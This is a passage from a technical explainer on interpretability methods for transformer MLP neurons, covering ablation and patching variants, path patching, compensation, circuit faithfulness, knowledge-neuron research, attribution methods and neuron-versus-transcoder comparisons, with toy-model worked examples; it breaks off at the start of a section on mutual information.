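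Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal activations. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only the information that varies across the dataset and keep what is constant. The mean can still be a value the neuron never takes, since a neuron that is always at either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5. Resampling avoids this, but each draw brings in information about some other input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation gives the effect of the average activation, while resampling gives the average of the effects. In the table, the two results differ because b's ReLU makes the response nonlinear.

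A combination of neuron values can be unnatural even when each value is natural on its own. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the individual values inside Mistral 7B's attention heads. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation, but to between 18% and 27% with resampling. They resampled values from runs on random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so the result is evidence against using unrelated inputs more than against resampling in general.

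Patching from a matched input gives the most specific comparison. It assumes that the two inputs differ only in the property of interest, and it can't measure the effect of a neuron that has the same activation on both.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these methods on one scale. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two inputs, and Δ the other activation minus the clean one. Replacing the activation with v then gives a dose of

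λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The clean activation is at +1, the midpoint at 0 and the other input's activation at −1. For neuron a, m is 1.25 and Δ is −1.5, so zero ablation has a dose of −1.67. This pushes the neuron well past its value on the other input, which is why zero ablation has a larger effect than patching. If the two activations were 2.0 and 1.8, the dose would be −19. The dose from the same method can therefore vary greatly between pairs of inputs.

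These differences can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the gap between the correct and incorrect answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model depended on this constant contribution, but there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

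### Isolating one path

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a neuron. Path patching instead changes what one chosen receiver gets from it. To isolate the path from neuron a to neuron b:

1. Run the model on both inputs and save the activations.
2. Take the residual vector that b reads on the clean input, before normalisation. Subtract what a wrote on the clean input and add what a wrote on the other input.
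3. Compute b's activation from this edited vector.
4. Run the clean input again with b fixed at that activation and a left unchanged. Record the score.

With x for the residual vector at b's layer, the second step is

x_edited = x − a_clean·w_out + a_other·w_out

*Observable Propagation* (2023) gives the same formula for components in general. In the toy example, b's activation becomes 0.65 while a stays at 2.0. The score rises from 1.6 to 2.25, so the path through b has an effect of −0.65. Patching only the direct path from a to the score gives a score of 0.4, an effect of 1.2. The two effects add up to the total effect of 0.55 because b's output goes straight into the score. In a real model, normalisation and later nonlinear blocks can make the sum of the path effects differ from the total effect.

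*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used path patching on sentences about a war, which the model should complete with an end year later than the start year. To test the layer 10 MLP block's direct effect on the logits, the study replaced the block's output only on the direct path to the logits, using its output for a war that began in 1701. Layer 11 still received the original output, so it couldn't compensate for the change.

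An analyst also has to decide which indirect routes to block. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), an early source of the method, describes how to block routes through intermediate attention heads. To isolate the link between two MLP neurons, the analyst must also hold the MLP layers between them at their clean values, as in the steps above.

### Patching in the other direction

Noising copies a neuron's activation from the other input into the clean run. Denoising runs the other input and restores the neuron's clean activation. The two methods can give different results when more than one neuron's activation differs between the inputs.

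Suppose the other input also lowers the constant in b from 0.9 to 0.1. Noising still gives an effect of 0.55, because it leaves the constant at 0.9. On the other input, b is off and the score is 0.4. Restoring a to 2.0 raises the score to 1.6, so denoising gives an effect of 1.2. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the noising effect minus the denoising effect, here −0.65, an interaction effect. It measures how much a's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

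They compared the two methods on attention heads. When the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.996. They also used a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". With replacement prompts in which no name was repeated, the correlation was about 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

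Closely matched inputs reduce these interactions, but they can also hide components. If the second prompt only swaps Mary and John, it still contains a repeated name. The heads that help detect the repetition then rank much lower under noising, because that part of their output hardly changes between the prompts.

### Compensation after ablation

Researchers studying GPT-2 Small's name-completion task also found backup heads, some of which contribute more after the heads that normally copy the correct name are ablated. *The Hydra Effect* describes compensation between whole layers. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the most systematic later study, by Rushing and Nanda, concluded that compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to normalisation. When a component's contribution disappears, the residual vector may become shorter, and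 dividing by a smaller number enlarges whatever remains. They attributed another part to a few late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this opposition exists before any ablation. Suppose a later neuron always subtracts 0.3a from the score. Patching a from 2.0 to 0.5 removes 1.2 of a's direct contribution, but the later neuron also subtracts 0.45 less, so the total effect is a drop of 0.75. The later neuron appears to compensate for the patch, although it subtracts 0.3a both before and after. Neuron b in the toy example is different because it is off on the clean input and turns on only when a falls below 1.8.

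To distinguish the two cases, the researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They set the activations of one or two influential neurons to a range of values and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed at each value. If a component switched on only after the influential neurons' contribution was lost, its response would be flat and then rise. Within the range of natural activations, the responses were nearly linear. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the influential neurons.

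Components also tended to have steeper slopes when their reading weights more closely matched the direction the influential neuron writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But the match also correlated with how much each component contributed in the unmodified model, so it isn't specific to compensation. The study covered one task and used components selected because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so it can't establish how common opposing neurons are in general.

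### Faithfulness and completeness

A single-neuron effect can be small because another neuron does the same job, so researchers also test sets. A set C is faithful if the model still behaves normally when every component outside C is ablated. The usual measure is the difference between two scores:

faithfulness gap = score of the full model − score with only C intact

A gap near zero means that C is enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't mean that C contains everything relevant. For a set to be complete, removing any part K of C should affect C alone and the full model in the same way:

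completeness gap = score of the full model without K − score of C without K

This must be close to zero for every choice of K. Some papers use "completeness" for a simpler test, which ablates all of C and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

In the original toy example, the set C = {a} is perfectly faithful under zero ablation, because removing b leaves the score at 1.6. But the set is incomplete, because removing both a and b reduces the score to 0, while removing only a reduces it to 0.9 because b compensates. Faithfulness also depends on the replacement value. Fixing b at 0.65, its value from the other input, gives a score of 2.25 instead of 1.6.

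Real circuits show similar effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 attention heads in the published circuit for the name task, which lowered the score by about 4.8. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other heads raised the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but that would not have predicted their effect after the circuit was ablated, when they lowered the score by 1.08.

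Testing every subset is possible only for small sets, since 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets. Yavuz tested all of them for each group of 12 neurons selected on the two-fact questions. Patching a full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while patching random neurons never did. The smallest subset sufficient to produce this preference had one to eight neurons, and in eight cases a single neuron was enough.

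In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Neurons can therefore be sufficient to change an answer without being necessary. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak (a margin below 4 logits), compared with 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data.

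### Controls for small groups of neurons

The minimum control is to change random sets of neurons from the same layers, since changing any neurons may do some damage. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) compared each selected set with 20 such random sets. For the selected sets with the largest effects, it added 20 more control sets, matched for how often and how strongly the neurons activated. The matched sets rule out the possibility that any equally active neurons would have had the same effect.

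But the capital-city neurons passed the random control and still had no detectable connection to particular capitals. Similarly, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that suppressing seven to nine neurons significantly changed answer accuracy, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers did not. Because the suppression was a form of zero ablation, this result shows that the model depends on these neurons, but not that they carry information about hallucination. Replacing their activations with values from comparable inputs would be a better test.

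Testing neurons only on the inputs used to select them also exaggerates their effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided this by testing neurons on different tasks from the ones used to find them, and by replacing activations with values from an alternative input instead of zero.

Even patching can cause general disruption. When Yavuz patched the two-fact neurons with activations from an unrelated question, the margin typically fell by 85 to 92% of its original size. Activations from the matching question lowered it by 152 to 189%, enough to reverse the answer. Much of the effect therefore didn't depend on the matching intermediate answer. This was a pilot study with at most 11 questions per model, and Yavuz intervened only at the last token.

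The evidence is stronger for some single neurons. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues swapped one neuron's activation between true and false versions of the same statement. This reduced the model's preference for the correct verdict by 53%, averaged over 532 pairs. In the other three models, a reduction of 54 to 57% required swapping two neurons. Since the paired statements differed only in the claimed fact, a constant contribution like that of the capital-city neurons can't explain the result.

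### What happened to knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the best-known claim about individual neurons, that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" could be traced to a few MLP neurons, typically two to five. They found these neurons with a gradient method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. Setting the neurons to zero lowered that probability, and amplifying them raised it. They concluded that these neurons stored the fact.

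Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words, but also of "scattered", which isn't plural but tends to appear before plural nouns. They argued that such neurons capture patterns of word use, which aren't necessarily knowledge.

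The effects were also too small to control the output. Suppressing the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Redundancy may partly explain this. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, where several neurons carry the same fact and ablating one leaves the others in place.

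A more recent replication, *Darkness Visible* (2026), challenges the claim that these neurons store facts. It applied the method of Dai and colleagues to 20 prompts at one layer and found many of the same neurons for nearly every prompt, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons make function words such as "the" more likely, and that attention supplies the facts. Because it tested only one layer and 20 prompts, it can't rule out fact-specific neurons elsewhere.

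Some researchers have since moved to learned features. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports that editing features removes private information more effectively than editing neurons. Others have found new evidence for specialised neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to one entity, such as a person, across many prompts. In Qwen2.5, multiplying such a neuron's activation by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity but largely didn't affect its recall of facts about others. Activating the neuron at a placeholder word could restore access to the facts. Six other models also had candidate neurons in their early layers, but the causal evidence for them was weaker.

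## Attributing an output to all neurons at once

Patching measures one neuron per run, which is too slow to search a whole model. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, and each has its own activation at every token, so testing all of them on a 12-token question would take about 2.9 million runs, or 16 hours at 50 runs per second. Researchers therefore estimate all the effects together from a handful of runs, then patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

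### What a neuron writes towards the answer

The simplest estimate counts only what a neuron adds to the logits without any help from later layers. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised final residual vector with that token's vector u. The neuron added n·w_out to the residual vector, so its share of the logit is

direct contribution = n · (w_out · u) / r

where r is the number that the final normalisation divided by in that run. If the score is a difference between two logits, u is the difference between the two tokens' vectors.

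In the toy model from the intervention experiments, the score is 0.8a + ReLU(0.9 − 0.5a), where the second term is the activation of a later neuron, b. The activation of a is 2.0 on the clean input and 0.5 on the other input, so its direct contribution falls from 1.6 to 0.4, a difference of 1.2. Patching a gave an effect of only 0.55, because lowering a also turns b on, which offsets part of the drop.

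Computing w_out · u for every token in the vocabulary gives a list of the words that a neuron promotes and suppresses, without any input text. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023), an early tool built on such projections, translates the vectors inside a model into words and displays them as a flow graph. The lists are most useful for late neurons, whose output reaches the logits almost unchanged. An early neuron may write a vector that resembles no word but that a later neuron uses, and its direct contribution to the logits would then not reflect its main role.

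### Gradient times activation change

To include the later layers, an analyst can use the gradient of the score with respect to the neuron's activation. This is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly and everything downstream responds. Multiplying it by the difference between the two activations gives

estimated effect = (n_clean − n_other) · ∂score/∂n

The method, called attribution patching, needs a forward pass on each input to save the activations and one backward pass, which uses the chain rule to compute the gradient of the score with respect to every neuron's activation at every token.

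In the toy model, b is off on the clean input and stays off for small changes in a. The gradient is therefore 0.8, and the estimate is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, the same as the direct contribution. With a at 0.5, b is on and the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the estimate is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Both estimates are wrong because the slope changes partway between the two activations.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along the way. The neuron moves in small steps from its value on the other input to its clean value, and the analyst computes the gradient at each step. In the toy model, b turns off when a reaches 1.8, so the slope is 0.3 from 0.5 to 1.8 and 0.8 from 1.8 to 2.0:

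0.3 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.39 + 0.16 = 0.55

This equals the measured effect because adding up a slope along a path gives the total change. With only ten equal steps, eight of the gradients are 0.3 and two are 0.8, and the estimate is 0.60.

The result is exact only if a single neuron's activation changes while the rest of the model responds. Doing this separately for each neuron would take even more compute than patching. In practice, many activations change together, so the gradient for one neuron depends on the activations of the others.

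Conductance changes the model's input instead. It gradually shifts the token embeddings from those of the other input to those of the clean one, and each neuron's activation changes along its own path. At each step, the method multiplies a neuron's gradient by the change in its activation, then adds up the products. If a rises steadily from 0.5 to 2.0, the total is again 0.55. For b, it is −0.65, because b falls from 0.65 to 0 and the score falls with it. One series of runs is enough for all the neurons, but a half-and-half blend of two embeddings doesn't correspond to any real text.

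Arora and colleagues point out that a widely used variant of this method averages the gradient over all steps and then multiplies by the total change in activation. This makes no difference if the activation changes at a constant rate. But suppose the activation a follows 0.5 + 1.5t² as t goes from 0 to 1, rising slowly at first and quickly at the end. Conductance still gives 0.55, while the variant gives 0.50 because it gives too much weight to the early steps, where a changes little.

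### Relevance-propagation rules

Another approach makes a single backward pass but changes the rules for it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a model's output among its parts so that the shares add up to the output. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, the method treats several quantities as constants, fixed at their values on the clean input:

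| Operation | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | the number it divides by |
| Swish(x), which is x times a sigmoid of x | the sigmoid |
| Attention | the weights that each token gives to the others |

Gated neurons need one more rule, the half rule, because multiplying each input by its gradient counts their activation twice. For example, the neuron with x_gate = 2 and x_in = 3 has an activation of about 5.3, which is 0.88 · x_gate · x_in with the sigmoid fixed at 0.88. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 0.88 × 3 × 2 = 5.3 for x_gate and 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.3 for x_in, or 10.6 in all. This double counting would repeat at every gated neuron along a path. The half rule halves both shares, to about 2.65 each. Arora and colleagues prove that, ignoring bias terms, the shares then add up correctly without the many backward passes that integrated gradients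 needs.

Shares can add up correctly without predicting the effects of interventions. In the toy model, the rules give 1.2, as the gradient did, because they also describe the clean input, where b is off. The rules can even do worse than the gradient. Suppose the final residual vector is (3, 0), a neuron wrote (2, 0) of it, and the normalisation divides by the vector's length. Removing the neuron leaves (1, 0), which normalises to the same vector as before, so the neuron has no effect. The gradient is correctly zero, but the rules fix the divisor at 3 and give the neuron two thirds of the credit. The rules also fix the attention weights, so a neuron gets no credit for changing where a later head attends.

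Only a comparison with patching can show whether the rules help in real models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made this comparison on the name-completion task, using 100 prompt pairs and eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention. They summed the scores over all the dimensions of a block's output before computing these correlations, so the result shows that RelP finds the right blocks and token positions, but not how well it ranks the individual neurons inside them.

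### From neurons to a graph

A list of important neurons doesn't show how they work together. Arora and colleagues therefore also estimate how much each neuron contributes to each later one. The strength of an edge is the source neuron's activation times the rate at which the target's activation changes with it. They then convert this to a share of the score:

flow = (edge strength / target's activation) × target's attribution

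When a is 0.5 in the toy model and the baseline is zero, the later neuron b has an activation and an attribution of 0.65. The edge from a to b has a strength of 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, so the flow along it is (−0.25/0.65) × 0.65 = −0.25. The direct edge from a to the score carries 0.4, so a's total attribution is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. On the clean input, the edge from a to b has a strength of zero and wouldn't appear in the graph, even though patching a on that input turns b on. An attribution graph describes the routes in use on one input and can omit a neuron that would compensate for a change.

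In a real model, one neuron's influence on another may pass through neurons in between. Stopping the gradient at the intermediate MLP blocks leaves only the direct edge, so the same route isn't counted twice in the graph.

To make the graph easier to examine, Arora and colleagues kept only the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution, which can have up to about 500,000 edges between them, and then pruned the weakest edges. They also removed any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. They computed the edges using the relevance rules with intermediate gradients blocked, which gave better circuits than integrated gradients or the same rules without blocking. With about 100,000 edges left, the circuit retained over 80% of the model's behaviour on a grammar task, but it was still far too large to read.

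Ferrando and Voita (2024) had earlier built graphs without gradients in *Information Flow Routes*. Their method starts from the residual vector behind a prediction and works backwards. That vector is a sum of contributions, and each contribution's share depends on how close it is to the sum. For example, the contributions (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), whose entries have absolute values totalling 4. The first contribution differs from the sum by 1, which leaves 3, and the second differs by 3, which leaves 1, so their shares are 75% and 25%. The method keeps the contributions whose shares exceed a threshold and repeats the procedure for each. The LM Transparency Tool (2024) displays these routes interactively, down to single attention heads and neurons.

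Information-flow routes show what a vector consists of, regardless of which answer the analyst wants to explain, which may be why they do poorly at finding circuits for a particular task. Arora and colleagues report a benchmark in which each method selects attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. The score measures how far the resulting circuits are from reproducing the model's behaviour, averaged over circuit sizes, and zero is perfect. Information-flow routes scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.74 for random selection and 0.08 for the relevance rules. Plain attribution patching between components also scored 0.08, so the relevance rules had no overall advantage in selecting whole heads and MLP blocks.

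### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues used these tools to test whether circuits need learned features. The standard view was that they do, because neuron circuits had required many more units than SAE feature circuits. In Pythia-70M, for example, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on a grammar task, while explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons.

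According to Arora and colleagues, the comparison used the wrong neurons. Earlier studies treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after the w_out vectors were summed, as neurons. These coordinates are increments to residual coordinates, which the architecture gives no special meaning, whereas the activations of the MLP neurons have a privileged basis.

Their main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence opening, such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each opening had a counterpart with a singular or plural noun swapped. For each kind, they computed attributions on 300 pairs, put the top-scoring units into a circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs. A unit at two token positions counted as two nodes. They replaced all nodes outside the circuit with their average activations and expressed faithfulness as a ratio:

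faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full score − score with everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.65, faithfulness is 0.9. They also computed this ratio with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact, when it should be close to zero.

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar results. These neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but switching to the relevance rules closed the gap. About 200 of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

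The advantage of activations over output coordinates also appeared in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It persisted when the researchers computed attributions by comparing each activation with zero instead of using the paired sentences. This is a reason for caution about Fay and colleagues' local analysis, because the residual coordinates they call neurons are of the kind that gave the much larger circuits.

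The claim that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features rests on four sentence types that all test subject-verb agreement, though, and grammatical number may be unusually easy to represent with a few neurons. Each SAE circuit could include an error node, a single unit that carries everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which should have made the SAE circuits look smaller. Neuron circuits have no such node, because the neurons add up exactly to the block's output.

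A circuit can also be small but hard to understand. Arora and colleagues studied the top 500 nodes for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the first noun, neurons in the middle layers tended to encode whether the noun was singular or plural. At the last token, neurons in the final layers encoded whether the coming verb was singular or plural. This pattern makes sense, but to see it the researchers had to study the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. The automatic description of the top neuron at the first noun begins with "presence of the token 'podem'", a Portuguese verb form.

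### Capitals, sums and antonyms

As a harder test, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An earlier study of a Claude model had used a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features can write to several layers, and found separate features for Dallas, for Texas and for Austin. Arora and colleagues attributed the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of that sum.

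They first removed 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit at many positions. Comparing activations with zero gives high scores to neurons that are always active, much as zero ablation does for the capital-city neurons that Yavuz tested. They chose 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from the 257 kept for the Dallas question and sorted them into six groups. They then tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4.

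| Group | Neurons | Did scaling change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 6 | yes |
| "state" | 6 | no |
| "Dallas" | 2 | yes |
| "Texas" | 2 | yes |
| "say a capital" | 4 | yes |
| "say Austin" | 3 | yes |

Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state, as one would expect if they represent the intermediate step. One neuron in the "say a capital" group had an effect across all 50 questions. In most cases, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state by scaling this neuron between zero and twice its normal activation.

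This shows that single neurons can control a step of the model's reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the six-group diagram describes the whole computation, because the researchers picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons, choosing ones with readable descriptions.

The addition experiment relied less on descriptions. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron whose attribution separated sums ending in that digit from all others with an AUROC of 0.9 or more, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. As a control, they searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing by other numbers. They found one for 2 and one for 5, both of which divide 10, but none for 3 or 7, so the search doesn't find a matching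 neuron for every way of grouping the sums.

Someone relying on the neuron descriptions would have missed this result. One neuron contributes almost only to sums ending in 7, yet its description is about years, with 2017 and 1797 as examples. The description is accurate for the texts that activate the neuron most, but it doesn't mention the last digit's role in addition.

Arora and colleagues also prompted the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found neurons for the language, for the word and for the property it describes, such as temperature, but none for the idea of an opposite. They also found no single neuron that determined the language of the answer. Some steps may be spread over many neurons or carried out by attention. If attention carries them out, the method would not show how the model computed where to attend, because it holds the attention weights fixed.

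### What the weights say about a neuron

An attribution score measures how much a neuron mattered on one input, but not what the neuron does to directions in the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze describe this effect using only the weights. For a gated neuron, they compute the cosine similarity of the output vector w_out with each of the two reading vectors. If w_in and w_out point the same way, the neuron adds more of what it detects, and if they point in opposite directions, it removes some of what it detects. The table shows their six classes, with 0.5 as the threshold.

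| | w_gate aligned with w_out, in either direction | w_gate not aligned with w_out |
|---|---|---|
| w_in and w_out point the same way | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| w_in and w_out point in opposite ways | depletion | conditional depletion |
| w_in and w_out not aligned | proportional change | orthogonal output |

In a proportional-change neuron, the gate detects the direction the neuron writes, and w_in determines how much of that direction to add or subtract. An orthogonal-output neuron writes in a direction unlike both of the directions it reads.

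A threshold of 0.5 is strict, because two random vectors with thousands of entries almost always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Even so, a quarter of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B fell into one of the first five classes, and about half did in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional-enrichment neurons. Depletion was more common near the end of the network. The 12 models were similar in these respects, but older models with ungated neurons differ. In GPT-2, depletion neurons appear mostly in the earlier layers.

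Very few neurons simply copy what they read. Among neurons with unrelated reading vectors, the similarity between w_in and w_out is usually well below 1, so an enrichment neuron also adds something related to what it reads. For example, it might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin".

The two reading vectors of a neuron are usually close to perpendicular, but Gerstner and Schütze often found both pointing partly towards the same word. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these reading vectors has a large positive activation only if both entries of its input are positive, while a neuron that used (1, 0) twice would ignore the second entry. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it makes a neuron more selective.

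A neuron's class doesn't fully determine its behaviour on a given input. One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B removes "again" when its activation is positive. But Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, so if x_gate is −1 and x_in is 2, the activation is −0.54 and the neuron adds "again". Gerstner and Schütze saw this after words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation. An analyst can get the sign right by checking the neuron's activation on that input.

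They chose six late neurons as their main case studies because these seemed easy to interpret, and they did not run ablations. The link they propose between enrichment neurons and factual recall is therefore still a hypothesis. Depletion neurons could also be one source of the opposing contributions that Ahmad and colleagues measured in late layers. Comparing weights with patching results could test this.

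### Neurons or learned features

Transcoders have a structural advantage over SAEs for building graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, explains that they allow attribution from feature to feature through an MLP block. An SAE feature before the block influences one after it through thousands of neurons, and the nonlinearity makes that influence vary with the input. A transcoder feature reads from the block's input and writes to its output. With attention weights and normalisation fixed, its influence on a later feature's input is its activation times the dot product of its output vector and the later feature's reading vector.

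But MLP neurons also read from the block's input and write to its output, and they need no extra training. The case for transcoders therefore depends on whether their features are better units. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who introduced transcoder attribution graphs at Anthropic, found that when a model uses only its most active units, neurons reconstruct the MLP block's output less accurately than transcoder features do and distort the model's predictions more.

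Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed both results in Gemma 3 4B. They then kept the most active neurons at each token and corrected the neurons' combined output with one trained linear map. This brought the predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the reconstruction was still much less accurate. They conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. The comparison is fair to neurons as a basis, but the correction requires some training, so neurons lose the advantage of needing none.

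Results for whole attribution graphs were mixed. One measure compares how much of the influence on the output runs through the chosen units with how much runs through error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons on this measure, but transcoders trained with a different method, TopK, did not.

The two kinds of graph also overlap. Features whose weights match a single neuron make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers, for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers, they make up a third or less. These features can have large effects. Earlier work had identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that help it add numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing those features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.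 Other features that wrote to the same directions did not have a strong effect.

The disagreement now centres on the features that match no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski give several reasons to doubt that these reflect the model's own computation. When they trained transcoders twice from different random starts, only about 22,000 features in a dictionary of a million reappeared in the second run. That is close to the layer's 20,480 units, counting positive and negative activations separately. In transcoders trained with TopK, many of the unmatched features also stayed close to their random starting directions. With another training method, most of the features in use moved away from their starting points, so this part of the argument depends on how the transcoder was trained.

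They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP block respond to small changes in the input. The alignment was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron-matching features alone, but only 0.05 for all the other features together. This follows partly from the definitions, because the block's response is the sum of its neurons' responses, so a feature that copies a neuron will resemble one term of that sum. Features that combine many neurons could still have matched the total, but they mostly didn't. The whole transcoder's alignment of 0.3 is also low, which is a reason for caution about any graph built from the transcoder.

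However, transcoders represent some things that single neurons don't, such as the common two-word phrases that almost no neuron detected. Similarly, when Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", it used three layer-22 neurons that also respond to unrelated things, whereas transcoder features that mixed two to four neurons responded only to "red". The red inputs formed a separate cluster within the activations of one of these neurons, which suggests that the model distinguishes them and that the feature isn't just an artefact of training. Mixture-of-experts models may need such features less because they have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, single neurons matched about a fifth of the two-word phrases.

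An analyst studying the late layers can therefore reasonably start with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 active neurons per token and treating the positive and negative activations of each as separate units. Because a neuron's two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, are nearly perpendicular, a large positive activation indicates an input along w_gate + w_in, and a large negative one indicates an input along w_gate − w_in. These two directions often have different meanings. For early layers or very specific concepts, a transcoder may find units that match no neuron. If such a unit is important, the analyst should check that it reappears when the transcoder is retrained, and that changing the corresponding direction in the original model has the effect the graph predicts.

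## Measuring information in bits

Patching and attribution measure how much a neuron affects the output. Information theory provides a separate measure, in bits, of how much information the neuron's activation carries about the input. This is simple to calculate for one neuron and one label, but for a whole layer the result depends heavily on the analyst's choices.

### Entropy and mutual information

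The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. If each value y has probability p(y), the entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If half the texts in a sample are French and half are English, the language label has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% are French, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because guessing "French" would usually be right.

The mutual information between a neuron X and a label Y is the drop in the label's entropy when the neuron's state is known:

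I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains, averaged over the neuron's states. Suppose a neuron is on for 80% of French texts and 20% of English texts, with equal numbers of each. When it is on, the text is French with probability 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits of entropy. The same amount remains when it is off, so the neuron carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the language, although guessing the language from it would be right 80% of the time.

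Conditional mutual information is what X adds about Y when a third variable Z is already known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

If a second neuron is on exactly when the first is, each carries 0.28 bits alone, but the two together still carry only 0.28 bits.

Real activations are continuous, so the analyst usually divides their range into bins. More bins preserve more detail, but they also make it easier to mistake chance patterns for information. With 100 texts and 30 equally filled bins, each bin holds three or four texts, whose labels often agree by luck. A neuron unrelated to the language would seem to carry about 0.27 bits, nearly as much as the genuine detector. Shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation shows how much of an estimate is due to chance.

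### Two neurons that carry information only together

Suppose neuron A is on when the subject of a sentence is plural, and neuron B is on when the verb is plural. The label M is 1 if the subject and verb disagree. The sample contains equal numbers of all four combinations:

| A (plural subject) | B (plural verb) | M (disagreement) |
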